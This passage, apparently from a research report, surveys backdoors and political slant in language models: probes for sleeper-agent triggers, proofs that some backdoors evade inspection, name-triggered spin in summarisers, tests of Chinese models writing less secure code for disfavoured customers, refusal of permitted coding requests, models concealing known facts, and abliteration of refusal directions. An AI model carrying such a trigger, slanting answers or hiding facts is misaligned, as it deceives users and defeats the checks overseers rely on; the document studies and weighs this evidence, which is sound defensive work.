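The method is called a probe, and it takes very little data. The researchers gave the model two short texts. In one, a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes. In the other, it answers no. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text, as a long list of numbers, and subtracted one list from the other:

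d = a(yes) − a(no)

The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of possible internal activity. For each new prompt *x*, the probe calculates how far the model's activity points in that direction:

score(x) = a(x) · d

A high score from the probe predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers did not use the trigger or any insecure code to build the probe. Even so, a prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than one that would not in more than 99% of pairs. The same method found no such difference in a version of the model with no backdoor.

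One reason for caution is that Anthropic's researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did badly, the best reached 95.3%. The difference between prompts with and without the trigger was apparently so prominent in these models that even a randomly chosen direction could detect it. Anthropic says this prominence may be a by-product of how its researchers planted the backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (2026) suggests it could arise because training a model to treat "2023" and "2024" in opposite ways tends to split its internal activity into two clearly separate groups.

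These warnings are mainly about whether a probe would catch a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it. They apply less strongly to backdoors, because a real attacker also has to plant the behaviour and may leave a similar mark. But an attacker could use another method, or a vaguer trigger than a year, and the test cases can't show what mark that would leave.

A probe also gives no warning until a prompt with the trigger arrives, so someone has to run it on every request and decide how high a score should raise an alarm. The 99% figure isn't enough to set that threshold, because it measures how well the probe ranks prompts, not how many false alarms it would produce in daily use.

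### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

All these methods look for traces that known backdoors happen to leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a backdoor has to leave any. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a program that judges loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few minor details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves the loan.

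Suppose honest training produces a program *h* and dishonest training produces *h′*. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1] | is negligible.

Any test that runs in a reasonable time is at most negligibly more likely to raise an alarm on the backdoored program than on the honest one. In cryptography, a running time is reasonable if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and a difference in probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every such power.

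Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about hiding backdoors. One applies to any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), but assumes that the inspector can only send it inputs and see the answers. The backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. If signatures can't be forged, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored program and the original give different answers. The result does not show that the backdoor stays hidden from an inspector who can look inside the program.

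The other result is more troubling for open models, because it holds even when the inspector sees all the weights and the training data. The dishonest company trains the program correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To tell the backdoored program from a clean one, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that is assumed, but not proved, to be hard. The result covers only two simple kinds of classifier, those built on a technique called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. For the first kind, the hard problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, the problem is to find a hidden cluster of connected points in a random network.

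The proof does not show that anyone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model, which has many layers and a far more complicated training process. It also does not show whether the backdoors that escape full inspection would survive further training by a customer. If its assumptions hold, the proof does rule out an efficient scanner that works on every kind of model. A scanner's makers therefore have to show that it works on the kind of model and backdoor in question.

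Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result that favours defenders. It applies to attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which tell the model how to respond to each input. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, then the same training is also a method for learning what the triggers are. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it again and obtain a copy of the rule. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

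Pr[copy disagrees with the attacker's rule] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

Kaneko tested whether a defender could find a backdoor in the weights of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule that triggers the backdoor was learnable, the attacker could teach it to the model and the defender could recover it. When the rule was built on a hard cryptographic problem, neither could.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which are what a scanner is meant to find. Kaneko's proof also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as in the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues. It comes closest to describing an outsider who poisons training data. A dishonest developer, or a stranger who alters a finished model, could use methods the proof excludes. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that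 writes the secret directly into the weights.

### What an alarm would mean on a large hub

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how many models on public hubs contain one, but suppose a hypothetical hub has 100,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored. A scanner that detects 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones would flag 90 backdoored models and 1,998 clean ones.

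| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Passed | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or 4.3%, are real. The scan is still useful because it lowers the chance that a randomly picked model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800, provided the user picks from the models that passed. But somebody has to investigate more than 2,000 alarms, and most publishers of the flagged models have done nothing wrong.

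For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Microsoft's team scanned 13 clean models, but researchers would need to scan about 3,000 without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

A second, independent scan of the flagged models with the same error rates would leave about 81 real alarms and 40 false ones. In practice the errors might not be independent, since a clean model odd enough to set off a false alarm in one scanner may well do so in another. Microsoft's scanner has an advantage here because it returns a suspected trigger, which an investigator can test on the model.

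### Checking where a model came from

Users can check a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it, instead of searching the model for backdoors. This is often easier, but it doesn't show whether the model contains a backdoor.

| Measure | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum, a short code calculated from a file | The file is identical to the one the code was calculated from | Whether that file was safe; a malicious uploader can publish a correct checksum |
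| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact file | Whether the signer, or anyone who handled the model earlier, planted something |
| Signed record of origin | Who vouches for the model's history, and what history they give | Whether the record is complete and the listed changes were harmless |
| Published training data | What text the developer has made available for outsiders to search | Whether the developer trained the model on that text and nothing else |
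| Verified training | An agreed procedure, run on agreed data, produced these weights | Whether the agreed data already contained poisoned text |

Checksums and signatures work well against impostors and tampering after release. But *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* notes that confirming a model's source does not establish how it will behave.

Published training data can help researchers detect poisoning by outsiders, because they can search the text for suspicious patterns. The search is much easier if they already suspect a particular trigger. Otherwise, they may be looking for a few hundred documents among many millions.

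Verified training, which Goldwasser and colleagues discuss as a remedy for the backdoors they describe, would provide the strongest evidence against a backdoor. The developer would supply a mathematical proof that it had carried out the training as agreed. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their backdoor is hidden in them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method suits a company that only rents out computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the developer also designs the training, as the makers of language models do.

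### What a closed model's customer can check

A customer of a closed model can run very few of these tests. Microsoft's scanner and a checksum both need the model's files. A probe needs the model's internal activity, which the provider could monitor but the customer normally can't see.

The customer can still send requests and study the replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes starting with a harmless message such as "How are you?" and repeatedly feeding the model's answer back to it, to see whether the text drifts towards planted material. Hughes and colleagues mention audits that use a trusted model to generate questions for the suspect one, and say that some tampered models produce text stating that they have been modified. Tests like these may catch a careless attacker, but the first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues implies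 that, at least for classifiers, a careful attacker could defeat any test that relies on queries alone.

Results of backdoor tests stay valid longer for an open model. If a researcher finds a backdoor in a published file, anyone with the same file can confirm the finding, and users can compare checksums to see whether their copy is identical. A closed provider can change its model at any time, so a customer can't be sure that the version someone tested last month is the one they are using today.

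An honest closed provider can examine more than outsiders usually can with an open model, because it has the weights, the full training data and records of which employees changed what. It is therefore well placed to find out if an outsider has poisoned the data. Access to the weights makes the most difference when the provider itself is dishonest, since its customers otherwise have little evidence beyond its assurances.

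## What tests of widely used open models have found

To study backdoors, researchers planted almost all the ones described so far themselves. Their experiments show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone has done it to a model in public use. To find that out, outsiders have to test the released models. The best-known tests examine computer code written by Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

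### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for customers the Chinese government dislikes (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. They sent each task with a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The prompt described R1 as an assistant that generates code and usually added whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, which had nothing to do with the task. The researchers ran every task five times in each of 121 settings, because a model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250 requests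 per model.

A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). As a check, a person graded 85 randomly chosen answers, and the judging model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

CrowdStrike found that R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%. It also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but gives no overall rate for any of them.

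In a follow-up test by CrowdStrike, R1 built a web app for a Uyghur community with a sign-up form and an administrator's page. The app never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In these cases, R1 often planned the code in detail in the reasoning it writes before answering, then gave a one-line refusal. The refusals must come from the weights, since CrowdStrike used no other software that could have blocked the answer. They are a built-in slant (a political leaning or pattern of refusal that a model shows openly) rather than a backdoor, and a user who gets one knows immediately that something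 is wrong.

CrowdStrike's researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that training R1 to meet this requirement gave it negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code. They compare this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The comparison is loose because the best-known experiments went in the opposite direction. Researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation.

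Others described the result in more alarming terms. Cyber Daily quotes Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike division that did the research, warning companies that they may be using a "Loyal Language Model". FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, said the report highlighted the threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models, although CrowdStrike had found no espionage.

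### How easily chance could produce the Tibet result

CrowdStrike published no margins of error, but it is possible to estimate one. Each setting has 50 × 5 = 250 answers. Suppose that the 19% baseline also comes from a single setting and that all the answers are independent. The standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone would typically produce, is then

SE = √(0.272 × 0.728 / 250 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

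or 3.75 percentage points. The gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. If the added words had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 3% of the time.

That would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had planned only this one comparison, but it had 120 settings to compare with the baseline. By chance alone, three or four would show a gap this large, about half of them toward worse code. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad example, because the company gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet.

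These numbers depend on the assumptions. If CrowdStrike measured the baseline on enough answers to make its error negligible, the gap grows to 2.9 standard errors, and chance would produce, on average, less than one such gap in 120 comparisons.

The five answers to each task are probably not independent, either. R1 may make the same mistake all five times on a given task, so 250 answers provide less information than answers to 250 different tasks would. But R1 did the same 50 tasks in both settings, and comparing the settings task by task would cancel out much of the variation in difficulty. Without results for each task, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

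Pooling related settings would make small gaps much easier to detect. CrowdStrike's list of phrases gives 121 settings if the researchers combined 12 kinds of customer with 9 political descriptions (counting "none" in both lists) and then added 13 named organisations. Tibet would then appear in 12 settings, with 3,000 answers in total. With that many answers, a gap of only two points would be about 2 standard errors, and the researchers would need to test eight political phrases instead of 120 settings. CrowdStrike may have pooled settings this way when it called the effects of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong significant, but it doesn't say whether it did.

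The baseline may be the wrong comparison, because it mentions no customer, whereas the Tibet example mentions both a place and an industrial control system. The Washington Post had reported some of CrowdStrike's results in September 2025. According to midian182, in *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, these included a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. If that rate and the Tibet rate come from the same data, adding Tibet raised the number of vulnerable answers from 57 to 68 out of 250, a difference of 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly half of the published increase would then come from mentioning the industrial control system.

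One of the September results is harder to attribute to chance. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives an insecure-code rate of more than 42% when the code was for the Islamic State, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1 refused 61% of those requests. Even if the rate covers only the 39% of 250 responses that weren't refusals, it is more than 3 standard errors above 22.8%. The words in a system prompt therefore probably can affect the security of R1's code, but the clearest example, the Islamic State, isn't a specifically Chinese taboo.

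The grading could also have produced a false effect if the judging model's input included the word "Tibet" and that led it to grade more harshly. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the input included the system prompt. Random grading errors, by contrast, would mostly hide a real difference.

### Attempts to repeat the result

An attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed, but it was too small to be strong evidence against the effect. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that a team in a training programme for AI safety researchers tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers per task in each setting, and found no noticeable difference. With 100 answers per setting, a test would detect a true rise in the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% less than a third of the time.

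The team's judge also rated 85% of the baseline answers vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. A reader with experience in web security who reviewed the code agreed that it was very insecure. The two teams must have used quite different tasks or standards. Nobody can repeat CrowdStrike's test exactly because the company has not published its tasks.

Two larger studies looked at whether harmless details in a prompt affect code security. *SecDrift* (2026) varied the industry the code was for and found no significant effect. R1, one of the models tested, produced code for only 43% of the prompts, which makes its results hard to interpret. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) described users of different backgrounds to Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and found no systematic pattern in the security flaws. Neither study covered Chinese political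 taboos, so their results don't contradict CrowdStrike's.

The second study shows roughly how much such numbers vary anyway. An automatic scanner flagged 48 problems in GPT-OSS-120B's code when the prompt described no particular user, and between 34 and 71 when it described one. The highest count is 48% above the count for the neutral prompt, a larger relative increase than in the Tibet example. The comparison is rough because almost all these problems were minor and they were rarer than those CrowdStrike found.

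### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that does much of its work for the government, tested newer models in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), covers more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the firm asked for an administrator's console, a program for managing users' accounts, either for a US government agency or with no customer named.

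The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the customer was the US government. Scores for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's score fell by 18%. Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, so a Chinese origin did not reliably predict insecure code.

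Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It also saw no backdoors in the code, meaning secret ways into the finished programs. (That is a separate question from whether the model itself has a backdoor, which could make it write code with ordinary-looking mistakes.)

The technical appendix makes the 130% figure look less reliable. It lists 3,389 test runs covering eight tasks, 27 phrases describing the customer, five longer descriptions of the user and two languages. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of those runs for vulnerabilities. If they were divided evenly, that would be about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each combination of model and phrase. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the 130% figure may be based on more runs than that, but the appendix doesn't give the number of runs behind each result or any margin of error.

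One of the 27 phrases described a Chinese government agency, but the published charts don't show Qwen3-Coder's results for it. Those results matter because if a model writes longer or more complicated programs for any government, the programs may contain more flaws, whether or not the government is Chinese.

The longer descriptions are even harder to compare. The description of an American defence contractor included a list of security standards, while that of the neutral engineer had none. Such text can affect the code by itself, as *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) warns in its analysis of how surrounding material influences security.

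Booz Allen's test of refusals was better designed. It asked models for tools that would help US agencies deal with China, such as software to detect a Chinese hacking group, and for nearly identical tools aimed at Russia. Chinese models accepted the Russian versions, so they weren't simply refusing military or government work. On the China tasks, the average refusal rates were 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi, 8% for DeepSeek and 2% for Claude.

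The appendix also says that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", which can't be right if DeepSeek refused 8% of the time. Even so, the differences between models are large enough to suggest that refusals depend on how each company trained its model.

Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and uses the results to argue for keeping Chinese models out of government systems. This makes the missing counts and error margins more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the measurements.

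### Attacking the finished programs

A grading model can mistake safe code for unsafe code. Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of open models, avoided this problem by running the generated programs and attacking them. According to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), Hirundo repeatedly asked a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights to build the same web service, changing only the customer. The model built 190 copies for each of the main customers.

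*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded on 70% of the programs Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one. Booz Allen's charts lack this kind of comparison. With 190 programs for each contractor, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. Programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were also 28% more likely than those for a neutral customer to let any user read everyone else's private data. Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the average effect across Qwen3-Coder's work is probably smaller.

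Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its political alignment, and says that the three gaps it had reported disappeared. Luria argues that this proves the problem is in the weights and comes from that alignment. CrowdStrike had already shown that the problem is in the weights by testing R1's weights without any surrounding service.

The second part is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Even if the gap between the American and Chinese contractors fell from 11 points to zero after the retraining, chance could explain the change. It would be only about 1.6 standard errors, because each model's gap has its own margin of error. The gap between the American contractor and a neutral customer was still significant after the retraining. A better experiment would include a third copy of the model, retrained by the same amount on something unrelated to politics.

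Hirundo's announcement calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", but its appendix says the study cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose. By 1 November 2026, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

Whatever its cause, the flaw would be a problem for a company that runs such a model itself. Luria notes that self-hosting doesn't help, because the weakness is in the code the model writes. A closed model trained the same way could write the same code, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the model or the provider's other software was responsible.

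### A planted trigger, a side effect or noise

These results have three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Which customers would get worse code | What the flaws would look like | What a larger, fairer test would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody planted a trigger | The targets that person chose | Probably a few recurring weaknesses that the attacker knows how to exploit | The gap remains for those targets |
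| A side effect of political training | Anyone the training linked with something bad, including groups outside China | Ordinary mistakes of many kinds, perhaps with worse work on other tasks too | The gap remains and is largest for customers the model often refuses |
| Noise or faulty measurement | No consistent group | The same mistakes as in the model's other code | The gap disappears |

To tell them apart, researchers would first have to rule out noise. They would choose a few triggers in advance and pair each with a close match, such as an industrial control system in Tibet with one in Nepal. They would use new tasks, attack the finished programs, and hide the customer's identity from anyone grading the code. They would also have to report refusals separately, because the tasks a model agrees to do may be easier or harder than the ones it refuses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a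 rise from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 independent answers on each side of the comparison, which is well within a security company's means.

If the gap remained, the researchers could test many more customers, including some that are controversial in the West but not in China. They could sort the flaws by type and give the model other tasks, such as arithmetic or translation, for the same customers. A planted trigger for insecure code should not make the arithmetic worse. They could also remove the political training and retrain a control copy on something neutral. If a developer has published a version of the model from before the political training, the researchers could check whether the gap was already there.

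None of this would rule out a planted trigger, because a careful attacker could imitate ordinary mistakes. Training data or internal company records would be much better evidence of intent.

The evidence fits a side effect better than a planted trigger. R1's code was worst for the Islamic State, which DeepSeek had no obvious reason to target, and R1 often refused those requests. One of Booz Allen's examples also fits a side effect. MiniMax's reasoning cited a rule against military work, but the model wrote the requested code anyway, with six references to outside software that didn't exist. That is only one case, though, and noise is still a serious possibility for the smaller gaps, including the Tibet example. The refusals are much better established because the differences are large and both CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found them.

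### Malicious files and the record on real backdoors

Some files on model hubs are malicious, and reports of them can be mistaken for evidence that the models themselves are backdoored. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face whose files ran harmful code when loaded, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer.

This is ordinary malware of the kind that the SafeTensors format blocks, distributed with a model. It runs before the model generates any text and would do the same harm if the weights were random numbers.

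The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, found another weakness when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, agents built on them were 12 times more susceptible to hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions divert an agent from its user's task. This is a good reason to be careful with such agents, but it differs from a backdoor because any outsider can exploit it, and nobody needs to have planted anything during training.

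There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer hiding a backdoor in a major open model. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (July 2026), Albergotti wrote that American officials feared backdoors that would steal users' information, but that nobody had solid evidence of them. Hirundo's study three months later did not provide that evidence, because it could not determine intent.

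These test results are only mildly reassuring. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and the same is true of any model with a well-chosen trigger. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen tried phrases that an informed person would guess, so they would have missed a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string or the name of one small company.

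## Political slant carried inside a model

An attacker could also build a backdoor that changes the opinions a model expresses instead of the code it writes. A model that praised one politician whenever the name came up would be spreading propaganda to its users. But a slanted answer can have other causes. The developer may have trained the model to take a government's side openly, which is a built-in slant, or the model may have picked up propaganda from public text without the developer intending it. A single answer looks much the same in all three cases, but they differ in who is responsible and what a user can do about it.

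### Slant that depends on a name

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, altered a news-summarising model so that it wrote more favourable summaries whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. In most backdoor experiments, the trigger makes the model do something plainly wrong, but a summary has no single right answer, so it can be accurate and still be slanted the way the attacker wants. The attacker also doesn't have to insert the trigger into the user's text, because the name already appears in the news.

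Writing thousands of flattering summaries by hand would have been slow. The researchers instead connected the summariser to a second model that judges whether a text is positive, and used its verdicts in training. The training minimised

loss = α · L_main + (1 − α) · L_spin + (1/c) · [α · L_main′ + (1 − α) · L_spin′]

L_main is low when the model summarises ordinary articles well, and L_spin is low when its summaries of articles containing the trigger are positive. The terms in brackets limit side effects. L_main′ rewards accuracy when the trigger is present, and L_spin′ discourages a positive tone when the trigger is absent. The numbers α and c set how much each term counts.

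The share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the article contained the trigger word "Bolshevik", and hardly changed otherwise. The model's score for word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 41.7 to 40.2 with the trigger and didn't fall without it, so a customer who relied on that score would probably notice nothing. Fifteen other triggers, some invented names, raised the share of positive summaries by between 8 and 30 percentage points.

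The slant was often clumsy. One summary meant to be positive called an escaped lion "a badass lion", and about a third of the summaries stayed negative, partly because some news can't be summarised positively. But the summariser had only 140 million weights, and Hughes and colleagues later planted hostility towards one famous person in much larger chat models. Further training weakened the slant. After the researchers fine-tuned an altered summariser on clean articles, as a customer might, only 3.6 points of the increase remained.

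Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a defence. A tester inserts each name from a list into a set of ordinary texts and measures how much the model's output changes. If *x* is the average change for one name, *M* is the median for all the names, and MAD is the median distance from *M*, the tester flags the name when

(x − M) / (1.4826 · MAD) > 2.24

In a trial with 40 company names, this test correctly identified Twitter as the trigger in all three altered models. Facebook also scored high in one of them, probably because models represent the two names similarly. The tester has to think of the right name, but this is easier than guessing an arbitrary string because propagandists mostly care about people and organisations in the news. The test could still miss a slant against a small company or a local official.

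### State narratives in Chinese models

Built-in slant is much better documented than slant that appears only on a hidden trigger. Chinese rules on political content apply to AI services offered to the public in China. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration required before launch, according to the think tank CEIAS. Developers who train a model to follow these rules and then publish its weights pass that training on to users abroad.

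Refusals are the easiest sign of political slant to count. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared Chinese models with models from elsewhere. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of 145 politically sensitive questions, while the Western models refused 0% to 3%.

The US government's CAISI also measured how often models repeat official Chinese claims. It asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models.

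The rates behind "four times as many" were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1's answers agreed with misleading talking points 12% of the time in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. An English-speaking user of V3.1 would therefore see such claims about twice as often as a user of an American model, but still rarely. CAISI's announcement also quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but academics who were not promoting that message found a large difference too, which supports CAISI's result.

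CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528 on the same test, but only 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because CAISI had changed the questions. CAISI's next published evaluation of a leading Chinese model, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), covered capability and cost but gave no censorship score.

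Averages can miss slant that appears only on certain topics. Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies for *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They judged none of the models free of state guidance. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre but followed the party line on human rights in Tibet. The newer Qwen3 aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang when answering in English but cited Amnesty International's criticisms in Thai and Hindi, so English-speaking users can't assume they get the least slanted version.

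Some of the ten companies were foreign firms that had built products on Chinese weights. When asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, a model that the Japanese company Abeja built on Qwen2.5 once replied that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek V3, gave balanced information when asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when the question misspelled "its" as "it's", it said Taiwan had always belonged to China. Colville and colleagues think the typo, which looks like a backdoor trigger, simply made the model fall back on DeepSeek's original training.

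These examples show that slant can survive in a product, but not how often users would encounter it, because the researchers asked each question only three times and chose topics on which they expected slant. They describe the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking as closely aligned with government narratives, but CAISI, using a larger test, found the same model relatively uncensored in English.

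### How much of the slant users can remove

CTGT, a company in San Francisco, used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to write training examples for a different model, a technique called distillation, and checked whether the second model also became censored. Albergotti reported the experiment in July 2026 under the headline claim that censorship in Chinese models "can be undone". The experiment showed something narrower, because CTGT did not remove the censorship from a Chinese model.

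Distilling DeepSeek into OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did not transfer DeepSeek's censorship. Albergotti reports that CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and had AI models from four companies judge the answers. DeepSeek often refused the questions about China or gave answers that favoured the government. GPT-OSS-120B continued to behave like an American model, as cgorlla explains in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The training examples were finance tasks, which gave it little chance to learn Chinese politics.

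CTGT's result should reassure a company that wants to use a Chinese model to train an American one. It doesn't apply to a company like Abeja, which starts from the Chinese weights. The result also doesn't rule out all transfer between models, since *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship passed to other models through distillation, though imperfectly.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on retraining. The researchers wrote 90 questions on topics such as Falun Gong and Tiananmen, choosing ones that a Qwen3 model tended to answer falsely, and listed over 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights produced 26% of these facts over ten attempts at each question. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to China,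 it produced 73%.

The fine-tuning examples contained none of those facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Its later training had taught it to hide them, but this behavior seems fairly easy to disrupt. Even fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples helped the model answer truthfully, though no method that Casademunt and colleagues tried stopped all the false answers.

Most people who want an uncensored model download a copy that someone else has "abliterated" rather than retraining one. The developer compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction associated with refusal, and removes it from the weights. Some researchers instead look for a direction specific to politics. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that removing it made three of four models answer 32 sensitive prompts accurately. Pushing a model's activity away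 from refusal while it runs has also partly worked. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), this cut the political refusal rates of two small Qwen models from 81% and 89% to about a third.

A model that stops refusing can still be slanted. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), by a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared a recent Qwen model with its abliterated copy, both heavily compressed to run on a home computer. The original refused 23 of 27 requests about the events of 1989, and the copy refused none. But the copy still used official Chinese names for those events as if they were neutral. Its probability of answering yes when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China ranged from 0.77 to 0.98, depending on the language and script.

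For a broader measure, Ko used 16 pairs of statements, 14 of them taken from an earlier study. In each pair, one statement matches Taiwan's position and the other matches Beijing's. Ko calculated for each pair

score = P(yes to Taiwan's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

An average of +1 means the model always sides with Taiwan, and −1 means it always sides with Beijing. Ko asked in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

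| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, abliterated, with a four-sentence instruction | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |
| NVIDIA's Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |

The four-sentence instruction worked far better than abliteration, but it stated that Taiwan is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction, which was most of what the questions tested. The high scores therefore show mainly that the model follows instructions. Ko expects the opposite instruction would work equally well.

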